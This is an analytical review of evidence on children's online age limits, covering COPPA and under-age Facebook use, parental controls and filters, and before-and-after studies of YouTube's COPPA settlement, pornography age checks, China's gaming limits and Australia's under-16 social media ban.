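Only 19% of 10-year-olds had Facebook accounts, and about 14% of all parents of 10-year-olds helped their children set one up. Citron's *Parents Facilitating Facebook Use for the Under 13 Set* gives the second figure as 78%, which appears to be the share among parents whose 10-year-olds had accounts.

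Of all 1,007 parents, 36% said that their child had joined Facebook before turning 13, including some whose child had since turned 13. These children made up 72% of those with accounts. Of the parents who had helped a child to join under age, 90% said that Facebook had a minimum age, so few can have helped because they were unaware of one. Of the full sample, only 53% thought that Facebook had a minimum age. Within that group, 45% correctly put it at 13, 16% thought it was 18, and 35% believed that it was only a recommendation.

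When boyd and colleagues asked about online services in general, 78% of the 1,007 parents said they would let their child open an account below the age limit in some circumstances, and the other 22% would never allow it. More than half (54%) would allow it for educational purposes and 48% for contact with relatives, but only 9% because classmates used the service. Half said they would allow it only under supervision.

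Of these 1,007 parents, 89% thought Facebook should have a minimum age, and on average that group suggested 14.9, almost two years above the actual minimum. But 93% of all the parents wanted the final say over their own child. Given three options for the government's role, 48% chose a mandatory age recommendation like a film rating, 35% chose no role and 18% chose a legal minimum age. The most popular option resembled the ratings the ESRB already provided for games.

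A parent who wanted to let a 12-year-old play an M-rated game could buy it without breaking any rule. Facebook's terms banned 12-year-olds even if their parents approved, so a parent who approved had to help the child lie or ignore the lie. The survey therefore combines two kinds of failure: children getting past a weak check, and parents overruling a limit they thought was theirs to set.

### Whether the ban kept anyone out

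The ban might still have delayed some children. A jump in the share with accounts at 13 would be evidence of that, as with the chatbots' age limit. But parents reported a rise of only 14 percentage points between ages 12 and 13, after a rise of 23 points between 11 and 12.

Pew's surveys of teenagers, which boyd and colleagues cite, are less consistent. In a 2010 report, 46% of 12-year-olds and 62% of 13-year-olds used social network sites. In 2011, the figures among those who were online were 45% and 82%. The 2011 gap may mean that many 12-year-olds were waiting until they turned 13, or that they were reluctant to admit to an account they weren't supposed to have.

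In the 2010 EU Kids Online survey, 31% of online 10-year-olds used a social network, as did 44% of 11-year-olds and 55% of 12-year-olds. Under-13s generally used social networks more in European countries where the most popular site had no minimum age. Those countries may differ in other ways, but this is some evidence that even a limit based on self-declared age keeps out a minority of children. Children whose parents had forbidden social networks were also far less likely to use them. They may have been obeying, or stricter parents may have children who were already less interested.

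Taken together, these results suggest that the ban had a modest effect, probably concentrated among children whose parents also objected.

### The limits of asking parents once

The 2011 survey asked parents, so it missed accounts they didn't know about. But it found about the same share of 12-year-olds on Facebook as Pew, which asked the children themselves, found on any social network. This suggests that hidden accounts were not very common. Some parents may also have been too embarrassed to admit that they had helped a child lie. Harris drew the sample from an online panel of volunteers who could win a prize, and excluded parents who were under 26 or worked in the software industry. Weighting can correct for income or region, but not fully for the kind of person who joins such a panel.

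A single survey also can't separate a child's age from when the child grew up. Among children with accounts, 56% of the 13-year-olds but only 33% of the 14-year-olds had joined before turning 13. That is about 39% and 26% of all children those ages, while 55% of all 12-year-olds had already joined. Under-age joining seems to have been spreading quickly from one school year to the next. Facebook's fast growth at the time could be the main reason, but parents of older children might also have forgotten when the account began.

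The figures for 14-year-olds are suspect. Their reported average joining age is 11.7, but two-thirds of them reportedly joined at 13 or later. Both figures can be right only if the other third joined at about 9 on average.

### Under-13 accounts since 2011

A member of Facebook's advisory board said in 2011 that the company removed 20,000 under-age users a day, according to boyd and colleagues. That pace would amount to 7.3 million a year, close to the 7.5 million American under-13s who Consumer Reports estimated had used Facebook in the past year. But the removals presumably covered other countries too, and a child who lost an account could open another with a different email address, so the number of removals is weak evidence of how many children remained.

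More recent data suggest that under-age use is still common. *Prevalence and Patterns of Social Media Use in Early Adolescents* (Nagata et al., 2025) uses data from a large US study that follows the same children over several years. About 64% of participants under 13 reported using social media, and 68% of those users had a TikTok account. The researchers collected these answers around 2019 to 2021, partly during the pandemic, and asked about more than one platform, so the 64% isn't directly comparable with Facebook's 55% at age 12. Still, it gives no sign that another decade of COPPA had made the limit of 13 more effective.

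### TikTok and the 2019 order

Musical.ly, TikTok's predecessor in the United States, was a video app that opened in 2014 and didn't ask users' ages until July 2017. The US government sued the company in February 2019, alleging, according to PPC Land, that it knew a significant percentage of its users were under 13 and had received thousands of complaints from parents whose children had opened accounts without their knowledge. Surveys of parents tend to miss such families, though the complaints can't show how common they were.

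Musical.ly settled for $5.7 million. A federal court order in March 2019 banned further COPPA violations and required ten years of compliance reports. According to Constantin (2026) in *A judge won't lift the order TikTok priced at $100m*, the company also had to take down videos made by under-13s and either destroy improperly collected data or get parents' consent for it.

In August 2024 the Justice Department sued TikTok and its owner ByteDance, alleging that they had broken the law again. Biometric Update's *US sues TikTok for alleged violations of kids privacy court order* quotes the department's claim that the companies had spent years "knowingly allowing millions of children under 13" on the platform. For a time, users could skip TikTok's age question by opening an account through Google or Facebook. PPC Land reports that the government also alleged that human reviewers spent an average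 of five to seven seconds deciding whether an account belonged to a child.

The parties announced a $400 million settlement on 21 August 2026, in which TikTok admitted no wrongdoing, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). TikTok would pay $300 million at once and the other $100 million if the court ended the 2019 order. The settlement didn't require TikTok to change its conduct. MLex (2026) reported that the company had offered $1 billion in 2024.

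A TikTok employee described the company's current age checks in a sworn declaration supporting an end to the order. Every new user must now enter a date of birth. In 2023 and 2024, TikTok also asked existing users whose date of birth it didn't have, and banned those who didn't answer or gave an age under 13. Its software scans captions, biographies, audio subtitles and private messages for signs that a user is under 13, and staff review the flagged accounts. TikTok bans tens of thousands of suspected under-13 accounts this way. But as PPC Land points out, the declaration includes no estimate of how many children remain or how many bans are mistaken.

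Judge George Wu was not persuaded, and wrote in a tentative ruling on 18 September that the court "cannot determine that it constitutes a durable remedy", according to Shepardson (2026), in *US judge signals rejection of part of TikTok privacy settlement*. Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree* reports that he said at a hearing on 21 September that he would not end the order, because the government had given him no information about why he should. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) describes this as a rejection of the whole settlement, but Law360's narrower account fits better with the payment terms, under which only the last $100 million depended on ending the order. The order therefore remains in force, and its reporting duties run until 2029.

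### Meta's yearly count

A settlement with Meta should eventually produce better figures. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026) records that state attorneys general accused the company of violating COPPA by collecting data from under-13s on Facebook and Instagram, and that Meta denied this. A federal judge approved the settlement on 26 August 2026. According to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release*, Meta must build a prototype model within a year that predicts which users are under 13, and then set yearly targets for using it against their accounts. It must also certify each year how many such accounts it has acted against, and an independent auditor must check the number.

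That will be more reliable than a board adviser's remark, but it will still count only the children who are caught. A rise could mean that Meta is finding a larger share of under-13s or that more of them are joining. Distinguishing the two would require an independent estimate of how many under-13s have accounts, which would again depend on surveys.

Meta's promise to build the model depends on a release from the states. The attorneys general agreed not to sue under COPPA over children's data that Meta keeps solely to improve how it detects and removes under-13s. Without that release, Meta could have faced claims over the data it needed to find those children. The FTC, COPPA's main enforcer, is not a party to the settlement.

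### COPPA as a data law

This evidence doesn't show whether COPPA gave parents control over the collection of their children's data, which was Congress's aim. The law didn't require Facebook to exclude anyone, as boyd and colleagues acknowledge. They also cite a Center for Media Education study, which found that websites were collecting significantly less data about children a year after COPPA's enactment. The law seems to have achieved at least part of that aim on sites made for children.

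The objection is weaker for general services, because their data protection depends on the age check. A 10-year-old who truthfully enters her age can't join. If she claims to be 13, she gets an account without the parental notice, consent and right of deletion that COPPA was supposed to guarantee. Her mother may know about the account and still have none of those rights in practice, because the company has no record that the user is a child. Citron concluded that COPPA had "accomplished very little and risked a lot". That goes too far for children's websites, but it reasonably describes what happened on Facebook.

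A false age stays on the account. If a 10-year-old claims to be 13, the company will treat her as an adult when she is 15, and any protections it has for teenagers will switch off three years early.

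## Studies of parental controls

Game ratings and COPPA leave a decision to the parent. Parental controls are settings that help a parent enforce that decision by limiting or monitoring what a child does on a device, in an online store or within one service. Parents rarely use some of these controls. In early 2024, about 400,000 teenagers had linked their Snapchat account to a parent's, while some 60 million people aged 13 to 17 used the app each day, according to Snap's *Questions for the Record for Mr. Evan Spiegel* (2024). Home internet filters are much more common, but a British study found that 14- and 15-year-olds in homes with a filter were as likely to have seen sexual material online as those in homes without one.

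### What each control can do

| Control | What a parent can do with it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Content filter | Block websites, apps or games by address, category or age rating | Whatever happens inside a site or app that the filter allows |
| Purchase approval | Refuse a purchase and, in some stores, a free download | Free services that open in a browser |
| Time limit | Cut off a device or app after a set time or overnight | What the child does before the time runs out, and other devices |
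| Activity report | Find out afterwards about time spent, contacts or topics | Usually the messages themselves |
| Linked parent account | Change some of the child's settings within one service | Other services, and any use outside the linked account |

Parental controls work best on game consoles, which can block any game rated above a parent's limit. Apple's and Google's phone controls can block apps in much the same way, and add time limits and purchase approval.

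A filter that works by web address has to block the whole chatbot or none of it, because algebra help and romantic role-play come from the same address. An app's age rating also covers the whole app. Only the chatbot company can easily tell the two kinds of conversation apart, which is a good reason to put controls inside the service.

Filters have had trouble even with ordinary websites. The European Commission supported regular independent tests of them between 2013 and 2016. *Do parental control tools fulfil family expectations for child protection?* (Stoilova, Bulger and Livingstone, 2023) reports that the filters blocked pornography better than other harmful material, worked poorly in languages other than English, and blocked a worrying amount of innocent content.

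Social media companies have mostly chosen linked accounts. Fortune (2022) reported that when Snap launched its version, Family Center, in 2022, parents could see their teenager's friends and whom the teenager had messaged in the past week, but not the messages or the time spent on the app. The teenager could reject the invitation. Snap has since let parents see the average time their teenager spends on the app each day. Zuckerberg (2024) testified that parents can set time limits on Instagram and see whom their teenager follows.

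Chatbot companies began to copy this model in 2025. In March, Character.AI began sending parents a weekly email listing which characters their teenager talked to and for how long, but not what they discussed. In September, OpenAI let parents and teenagers link their ChatGPT accounts. A parent could then set hours when the teenager couldn't use ChatGPT and turn off features such as voice and memory, and OpenAI could alert the parent to signs of serious distress. Parents couldn't read the conversations. The teenager had to agree to the link and could end it later, although OpenAI would then notify the parent.

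In *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025), Meta promised controls over teenagers' use of its AI, starting with Instagram in early 2026. According to Meta, parents who supervise an Instagram account can now see which topics their teenager has asked Meta AI about in the last seven days. *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the company extended this in October 2026 to the separate Meta AI app, where parents can likewise see topics but not conversations.

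A list of topics gives parents some information, but little about their child's relationship with a companion bot. The label "friendship" could cover a question about a birthday present or a fortieth evening of confiding in the bot. There is still a good reason to withhold the conversations from parents, because some teenagers will ask about things they can't safely raise at home.

### How many families use them

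Three numbers matter for any parental control: how many families could use it, how many have switched it on, and how many still have it on months later. Companies tend to publicize the first and third. Zuckerberg told the Senate Judiciary Committee in January 2024 that over 90% of US guardians and teenagers who chose supervision on Facebook or Instagram were still using it after 30 days. Senator Dick Durbin then asked in writing how many users had any of these tools switched on. Meta's reply (2024) repeated the 90% figure but did not give the number of users.

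A safety feature can have a high retention rate even when few people use it. In December 2021, Meta announced that more than 90% of teenagers who set Instagram's Take a Break reminders kept them on. Internal documents in evidence at a 2026 trial put the feature's adoption rate at 1.8%, according to eNCA's *Instagram chief admits touting teen safety tool* (2026). If 90% of that group kept the reminders, about 1.6% of accounts ended up with them. Teenagers set these reminders themselves, so they aren't parental controls, but the same calculation applies to parental supervision tools.

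Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that use of the feature had since improved significantly, but he couldn't recall whether Meta had ever disclosed what share of teenagers' accounts had parental controls on. In May 2026, Meta said the number of US teenagers under supervision on Instagram had more than doubled in a year (Mathur, 2026, *Meta gives parents more visibility into teens’ Instagram algorithms*). Without a starting figure, the increase could be from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%.

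Snap's answer to the same Senate question was more useful. The 400,000 teenagers linked to Family Center were about 0.7% of Snapchat's daily users aged 13 to 17 worldwide. The share may have been higher in the United States, where Snapchat had more than 20 million teenage users (Spiegel, 2024, *Testimony of Evan Spiegel*), but it was at most about 2% even if every linked teenager was American. The chat service Discord also reported figures below 1%, according to The Hill. These numbers are nearly three years old, and Family Center was then only about eighteen months old.

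Surveys of parents give much higher figures:

- The EU Kids Online survey, which Stoilova and colleagues cite, found that 11% of parents of 9- to 16-year-olds used parental controls in Lithuania, 24% in Germany and about a third in Norway, Poland and Spain.
- In five countries that asked a similar question for another survey, including Italy and South Africa, fewer than 3% did.
- Among parents of 5- to 11-year-olds, 72% use parental controls to restrict time on devices, according to the Digital Wellness Lab.

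These surveys count any control on any device, including a forgotten filter on the family tablet, whereas Snap counted one tool in one app. Parents also use controls less as children grow up. In European data from 2010, 29% of parents of 11-year-olds used filters, compared with 15% of parents of 16-year-olds.

Some parents may also claim to use or know about tools when they don't. In a UK survey of adults who used video platforms, about four in ten knew of any safety measures without prompting, and nearly as many claimed to know about a measure the researchers had made up.

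Setting up controls also takes time. Parent Zone's *Are online safety tools giving us false hope?* reports that switching on every safety tool on a platform takes an average of 79 minutes, or more than ten hours for all eight services it reviewed. Within the previous year, 29% of the tools had changed. Few parents would need every tool, but a parent whose child uses several apps has to learn a different system for each.

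### Home filters and sexual material

*Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (Przybylski and Nash, 2018) is the best-known test of whether parental controls reduce what children see online. In both of its studies, parents said whether they used internet filters, and their children answered confidentially about what they had seen. The researchers then compared homes with and without filters.

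For the first study they used answers from 13,176 pairs of parents and children in 25 countries, collected in 2010 for EU Kids Online. The children were 11 to 16. About 23% of those without filters had seen some kind of sexual material online in the past year, against 16% of those with filters. Przybylski and Nash turned this gap into a "number needed to filter", the number of homes that must use a filter for one more child to avoid the material:

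number needed to filter = 1 ÷ (risk without filter − risk with filter)

The result was 15, with an error range of 12 to 20. For violent pornography, which far fewer children had seen, it was 77. In the study, only a result below 10 counted as a worthwhile benefit, so filters fell short on every measure.

Even this small benefit is probably overstated, because the comparison didn't adjust for age. Younger children were more likely to have filters, and they were also less likely to have seen sexual material for reasons unrelated to filters. If there were equal numbers of children at each age, the paper's figures for each age suggest that the gap would have been about 3 points even if filters had no effect, which is nearly half the difference found.

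The second study surveyed 1,004 parent-child pairs in Great Britain, with children aged 14 and 15. Przybylski and Nash registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, so they could not choose a favorable test afterwards. This time, 39% of teenagers had seen sexual material in the past six months whether or not their parents reported a filter.

The study concluded that filters were "entirely ineffective", which goes somewhat beyond the data. With about 470 teenagers in each group, the difference has a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way. This rules out the 10-point benefit the researchers were looking for, but not a benefit of about 5 points.

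The study might have underestimated the effect of filters for other reasons too. It counted a teenager who saw one image on a friend's phone the same as one who watched pornography at home every night, so it would have missed a fall in how much teenagers saw. The questions also covered nudity in films and health information. And some parents may have been wrong about whether they had a filter, which would make the two groups look more alike than they were.

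One result went in the opposite direction. In homes with filters, 14% of teenagers had seen violent pornography, compared with 7% in homes without. It seems more likely that some parents switched on a filter after discovering what their child had been watching than that the filter caused the viewing. The same thing could have hidden a real benefit in the other comparisons, and a survey that asks everyone only once can't show whether it did. Przybylski and Nash called for randomized trials.

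### Forty studies of parental controls

Stoilova and colleagues looked at a wider range of controls. They searched for research published between 2010 and 2021 and kept 40 studies, 30 of which reported outcomes. Seventeen found some benefit, 12 found no change, 6 found that controls restricted something useful, and 8 found harm such as family conflict or distrust. Some papers appear in more than one group, such as Przybylski and Nash's, which counts as a benefit for its European data and as no change for its British data.

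Findings of benefits outnumbered findings of no change 17 to 12, but this is weak support for controls. The benefits were generally small, and 20 of the 30 studies were surveys, which can't establish cause. Only one study, of American girls with a history of maltreatment, compared children's experiences before and after. It found that control software alone made no difference, but girls whose parents talked to them and supervised them with safety in mind encountered less sexual content and solicitation.

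Two other studies show how hard it is to identify a cause. Pupils at an Australian boys' school saw much less pornography after the school introduced a control app, but the school had also started media literacy lessons and increased the punishment for viewing pornography on its network. In Latvia, researchers found that children with parental controls were more likely to use the internet compulsively a year later. They attributed this to overly strict parenting, though parents may have installed controls because they expected a problem.

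Several of the studies that found no effect described how easily children get round controls. Stoilova and colleagues do not report how often this happens, and a single rate would probably not mean much, since a 7-year-old with a tablet and a 16-year-old with a laptop face very different obstacles.

Project MYST, a newer internal Meta study with the University of Chicago, also found that supervision and controls such as time limits had minimal impact on teenagers' compulsive use of social media, according to Geo News' *Parental control ineffective to curb kids' social media addiction*. The finding became public during a lawsuit in Los Angeles. It covers only teenagers' use of apps they already have, so it doesn't apply to controls that block an app altogether.

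### The case for leaving it to parents

The main argument for parental controls is that families differ and parents know their own children, so it doesn't depend on average effects. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), published by a technology policy think tank, argues that controls can accommodate those differences much better than bans or general age limits. One parent might welcome a chatbot that helps a 15-year-old practice Spanish but want it off at midnight, and another might want no chatbot at all. Ambrose praises, with reservations, a federal bill that Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026. The bill would let parents set time limits and privacy settings for chatbots, and turn off rewards and notifications.

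boyd and colleagues' survey showed that parents want this authority. A parent who knows about a control and leaves it off has made a decision, so low uptake isn't necessarily an objection to parental controls. Well over half of parents in EU Kids Online talked to their children about internet use, and many may reasonably prefer that to using software.

But between a third and two-thirds of parents in Norway, Germany, Poland, Spain and Russia didn't know whether or how parental controls would work. Stoilova and colleagues also found that parents who use controls tend to be more confident with technology and more involved in what their children do online. Controls therefore mostly reach children who already have an attentive parent. They're of little use to a child whose father works nights and has never opened the settings, or to one who moves between foster homes. Some of these children may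 also have more reason than most to want an AI companion.

Parental controls can also do harm when parents are engaged. Przybylski and Nash point out that filters that block too much are especially harmful to gay and transgender teenagers, who often rely on the internet for information about health and relationships. Some of their parents would choose the strictest setting to block that information.

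To reduce the effort for parents, Ambrose proposes an optional "child flag". A parent would set it once on a device, and apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for it. This would be much easier than using a separate system for every app, but it would protect only children whose parents switched it on. Parents could keep most of the same freedom if protections were on by default and parents could loosen them.

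### Controls that start on

Instagram has made some protections for teenagers optional and turned others on by default. Only 1.8% of teenagers turned on Take a Break reminders, and 8.7% turned on Quiet Mode, which silences notifications at night. Meta also put teenagers on its strictest setting for sensitive content by default, and 99% of them were still on it a year later, according to its 2024 reply to the Senate. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a reminder interrupts the user, while a content setting can go unnoticed. Even so, such a large gap is hard to explain without the default.

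George Volichenko, a former data scientist at Meta, testified that his team had wanted Instagram's Take a Break feature turned on automatically for younger teenagers. Management refused because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable", as quoted by Ortutay (2026) in *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature*. The core metrics were how long and how often people used the app. Meta made the feature a default in 2024, when it launched separate accounts for teenagers.

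Turning a control on by default doesn't make it effective. By the time of Przybylski and Nash's second study, British internet providers were switching filters on for new customers. About 49% of the parents surveyed said they used filters, roughly double the European figure from 2010, yet their teenagers had seen just as much of the material that filters are meant to block as teenagers whose parents didn't use them.

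Some safety features that companies advertise don't work properly. According to *A közösségi oldalak gyerekvédelmi funkcióinak 60 százaléka elbukott egy független teszten* (Horváth, 2026), independent researchers tested 86 safety features for young people on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube in 2026, and 51 failed. The researchers couldn't get nine of the 51 to work at all, judged that 34 gave inadequate protection, and found eight so deep in the settings that a child was unlikely to reach them. The platforms dispute several of the findings, and the test didn't include parents' supervision tools.

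It also matters who can turn a default off. Snap told the Senate that under-18s could change their default settings without a parent's consent, and that it had no data on how many had done so in 2023. According to Meta, teenagers can't loosen Instagram's newer content setting without permission from a parent who has set up supervision. A teenager whose parent never gets involved therefore stays on the strict setting, but would get no protection from an ordinary parental control.

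Meta's August 2026 settlement with the states extends this approach to how long and when teenagers can use Instagram and Facebook. Teenagers will have a default limit of 120 minutes a day across the two apps, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, which expected the new protections to arrive within four to six months. The California Attorney General's Office said that only a parent will be able to lift the overnight block. Direct messages are exempt from both the daily limit and the overnight block, according to Meta.

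A teenager who gave an adult's age at sign-up won't get these defaults unless Meta's age detection finds her first.

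## Before-and-after studies of age rules

It is hard to tell from surveys whether an outcome is due to a parental control or to the parent's reasons for using it. Studying a legal rule avoids part of this problem because the rule starts on a known date and applies whether or not a family wants it. Researchers have compared outcomes before and after four such changes. Australia's minimum age for social media and American age checks for pornography were meant to keep minors out. China limited the hours when minors could play online games, and a settlement with the FTC changed how YouTube handled children's videos without stopping anyone from watching them.

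### How difference-in-differences works

Suppose a state starts to require age checks for an app. Before the rule, 60% of its 14-year-olds use the app, and a year later 50% do. In a neighboring state with no such rule, the share falls from 58% to 55% over the same year. The app was apparently losing some of its appeal anyway, so the second change has to come off the first:

effect of the rule = (50 − 60) − (55 − 58) = −7 percentage points

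This difference-in-differences calculation assumes that the two states would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Researchers can check whether the states followed similar trends in earlier years, but not whether those trends would have stayed similar without the rule.

The method can also mislead if the rule affects the comparison group. If the researchers had compared the app with a rival that teenagers switched to because of the rule, the rival's gains would have made the first app's losses look larger than they were.

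### YouTube's videos for children

In September 2019, Google agreed to pay $170 million to settle charges that YouTube had broken COPPA by collecting data from viewers of children's channels without parental consent. Collins writes in *FTC Reaches Landmark Settlement Regarding Kids’ Privacy* that some of the settlement's requirements went further than COPPA. YouTube had to build a system for channel owners to label videos aimed at children, and it added software that looks for signs of such videos, such as toys, songs and child actors.

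The changes began on 1 January 2020 and applied worldwide. On videos labeled "made for kids", YouTube stopped showing ads based on a viewer's past activity and stopped personalizing search results and recommendations. It also turned off comments, subscriber notifications and the option to save a video to a playlist. Creators expected to lose a lot of money. Some who had tried turning off personalized ads saw their ad prices fall by 60% to 90%.

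In *COPPAcalypse?*, Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied 5,066 popular American channels between July 2018 and December 2020. They compared channels that mainly made children's videos with channels that mainly made other videos, and looked separately at channels that made both. They compared 2020 with the period before the settlement was announced, leaving out the months between to keep creators' early reactions out of the baseline.

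The version of *COPPAcalypse?* published in the journal *Management Science* reports that children's channels produced 18% less content than they would have done if they had followed the comparison channels. The proportion of original material fell by 9%, captions written by hand by 28% and viewers' ratings by 9%. Views fell by 20%. (Earlier drafts give slightly different figures for some of these.)

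The settlement changed what creators found worth making and what YouTube recommended, but it did not block children from watching any videos. A 9-year-old could watch the same cartoon on 2 January 2020 as on 31 December 2019, without an account or a parent's consent.

It's also unclear how much less children watched. View counts don't record a viewer's age, and a child who no longer got recommendations for a small cartoon channel might have watched a bigger one, or a gaming video without the label. In the 2024 draft, Johnson and colleagues found no significant drop in views for the quarter of channels with the most subscribers, which is consistent with some viewers moving to those channels. If others moved to channels in the comparison group, the true fall in viewing was smaller than 20%. But school closures in 2020 may have increased children's viewing more than adults', which would hide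 part of the settlement's effect.

The findings are better evidence about the companies' incentives. Channels that made both kinds of video shifted toward videos without the label, as expected when the label costs them money. The label also depended mainly on the creator, much as an ESRB rating depends on what a publisher submits. The FTC warned creators that each mislabeled video could cost them up to $42,530.

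In the best-known case, Disney agreed in September 2025 to pay $10 million (My Privacy Blog, *Disney's $10 Million Settlement*). The FTC alleged that Disney had labeled whole channels instead of individual videos, so some children's videos were marked "not made for kids" and YouTube collected data from the children who watched them. According to the FTC, YouTube had corrected the labels on more than 300 Disney videos in 2020, but Disney kept its policy. The settlement requires Disney to review its labels video by video, unless YouTube starts to determine viewers' ages in a way that makes this unnecessary.

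Disney's mistake affected data and advertising. Children could watch the videos with either label, so even perfect labeling would have left their access unchanged.

### Age checks for pornography

Laws on pornography sites are much closer to an ordinary age limit. Louisiana's law, the first in the United States to require more than a visitor's own word as proof of age, took effect on 1 January 2023. By January 2026, 25 states had such laws in force, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). The Supreme Court upheld Texas's version in 2025.

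Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, used Google data to find out what people searched for once a law took effect. For each state with a law, they built a comparison from a weighted mix of states without one, choosing weights so that searches in the mix had followed the same path beforehand. This is a relative of difference-in-differences called synthetic control. About three months after a law began:

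- searches for Pornhub, the largest site that complied, were 51% lower than in the comparison states;
- searches for XVideos, the largest site that did not comply, were 48.1% higher;
- searches for VPNs, which make a visitor appear to be in another place, were 23.6% higher.

The first two figures are percentages of different starting numbers, so they don't cancel out. But the pattern is hard to explain unless many people went to a site that didn't ask their age.

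We don't know how many of them were children, because Google's figures cover searchers of every age. Most people who look for pornography are adults. In most of these states, Pornhub's owner, Aylo, blocked all visitors instead of checking their ages, so adults had to go elsewhere too. In Louisiana, where Pornhub did check, Aylo said traffic fell by about 80%. Children can't have made up anything like 80% of its audience, so most of the missing visitors must have been adults who didn't want to show identification to a pornography site or who found another way in.

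Figures from the United Kingdom, where age checks for pornography became mandatory in July 2025, have the same problem. *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) cites a fall of 30% to 50% in UK access to pornography sites and growth of more than 1,000% in some VPN subscriptions. British traffic figures leave out British visitors who use a VPN, so part of the fall may not be real.

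The checks could still have reduced children's access. An 11-year-old who follows a link to Pornhub out of curiosity now reaches a check or a blocked page and may well give up, while a 16-year-old who searches for an alternative will probably find one in a few minutes. Search data can't distinguish these cases. The best evidence would come from surveys asking minors what they had seen, conducted before and after a law began, in states with and without one.

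The laws also leave gaps by design, because they generally cover only commercial sites where more than about a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) explains that they don't cover Reddit, which hosts a lot of pornography but much more of everything else. A similar threshold would also exempt a general chatbot that writes erotic stories on request. Sites that do check ages often do it badly. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026), a test of European adult sites, found no method that reliably withstood realistic attempts to get round it.

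Access to the largest site that complied fell sharply, and some demand moved to sites that didn't comply. It is still unclear whether fewer minors saw pornography.

### China's limits on gaming hours

China has gone further than any other large country in limiting minors' gaming. From November 2019, under-18s could play online games for 90 minutes on most days and three hours on public holidays, but not between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In September 2021 the government cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Players have to register with their real names and identity numbers. These rules mainly limit how much children play, although the 2021 rule gives them no lawful access from Monday to Thursday, except on public holidays.

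The most careful study of the 2019 version is *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023). It analyzed more than 7 billion hours of play from over 2 billion Chinese accounts, using data from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games. The study defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on at least six days a week, and compared the weeks before and after the rule. Heavy play on an account became 1.14 times as likely in a given week. The researchers had decided in advance to treat only a doubling as meaningful, so they did not interpret this as a real increase.

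The data didn't include players' ages, a serious weakness in a study of a rule about minors. This also left the study without a comparison group, the obvious one being adults. If under-18s held a fifth of the heavily used accounts and the rule cut their heavy play in half, the total would fall by only 10%, which a modest rise among adults would hide. The result makes a large fall in heavy play across all accounts very unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence about play among 14-year-olds.

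Tencent, China's largest games company, reported a very different result for the 2021 rule. In September 2021, under-18s accounted for 0.7% of the time people spent on its games in China, down from 6.4% in September 2020. Their share of spending fell from 4.8% to 1.1%. According to a 2022 industry report, more than three-quarters of minors played games for less than three hours a week.

Tencent had a strong interest in showing the government that it was complying. Its figures are also based on the registered owner of each account, so a child who plays on a grandparent's account is counted as an adult. Some of the fall must be due to children switching accounts. Tencent has used facial recognition to catch this, but the only evidence of how well that works is Tencent's own figures.

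The two sets of findings don't necessarily conflict. The 2021 rule was much stricter than the one Zendle and colleagues studied, and by then the government had connected games to a national identity-checking system. Unity's data also came from many smaller developers, which may have enforced the 2019 rule less thoroughly than Tencent did. Play on minors' own accounts probably fell a lot after 2021, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much minors kept playing on adults' accounts.

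### Australia's minimum age of 16

Australia provides the closest recent test of an age limit on a popular online service. Since 10 December 2025, social media companies have had to take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from having accounts or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty. The regulator, eSafety, initially applied the rule to ten platforms: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. The rule doesn't cover messaging services or online games, and parents can't permit an exception, as BFI's *Why Bans Fail* (2026) notes.

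The law covers accounts, not viewing. A 12-year-old can still watch YouTube without logging in.

*Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), eSafety's first compliance report, reported that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December and more than 300,000 others by early March. Meta (2026) counted more than 750,000 on Facebook and Instagram by the end of June, including over 500,000 that it had removed before the law took effect.

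However, eSafety warned against equating the number of accounts with the number of children, since many children had several accounts, some of which they no longer used. Surveys give a better idea of how many children lost access. Besides eSafety's survey of parents, the main ones are eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), which questioned the same children before and after the change; the study by Barnes and colleagues; and a poll by the research company Pureprofile, reported in AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026).

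| Survey | Who answered | When | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| eSafety, parents | 898 parents of 8- to 15-year-olds | January–February 2026 | Share of children with an account fell from 49.7% to 31.3% |
| eSafety, children | 803 children aged 10 to 15 | November–December 2025 and March–April 2026 | Share with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1%; share using a restricted platform fell from 85.9% to 81.5% |
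| Barnes and colleagues | 408 teenagers aged 12 to 16 | Just before the law and about three months after | Daily use of social media fell from 78% to 69% at ages 14–15 and rose from 80% to 89% at 16 and over |
| AdNews (Pureprofile poll) | Under-16s | Published June 2026 | 78% still used social media platforms |

Australia has roughly 2 million children aged 10 to 15. By their own answers, about a million had an account before the law, and about 200,000 fewer had one three months later. That fall is real but small compared with the 5 million accounts removed.

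The parents reported a much larger drop than the children did. The parents had to remember whether their child had an account before December, and some evidently didn't know about current use. Among children who had recently used social media, eSafety found that the share whose parents were unaware of it rose from 23% to 33%. A child who has lost an account her mother knew about may not tell her about the next one. The children's answers are probably more accurate, although they also had some reason to hide an account.

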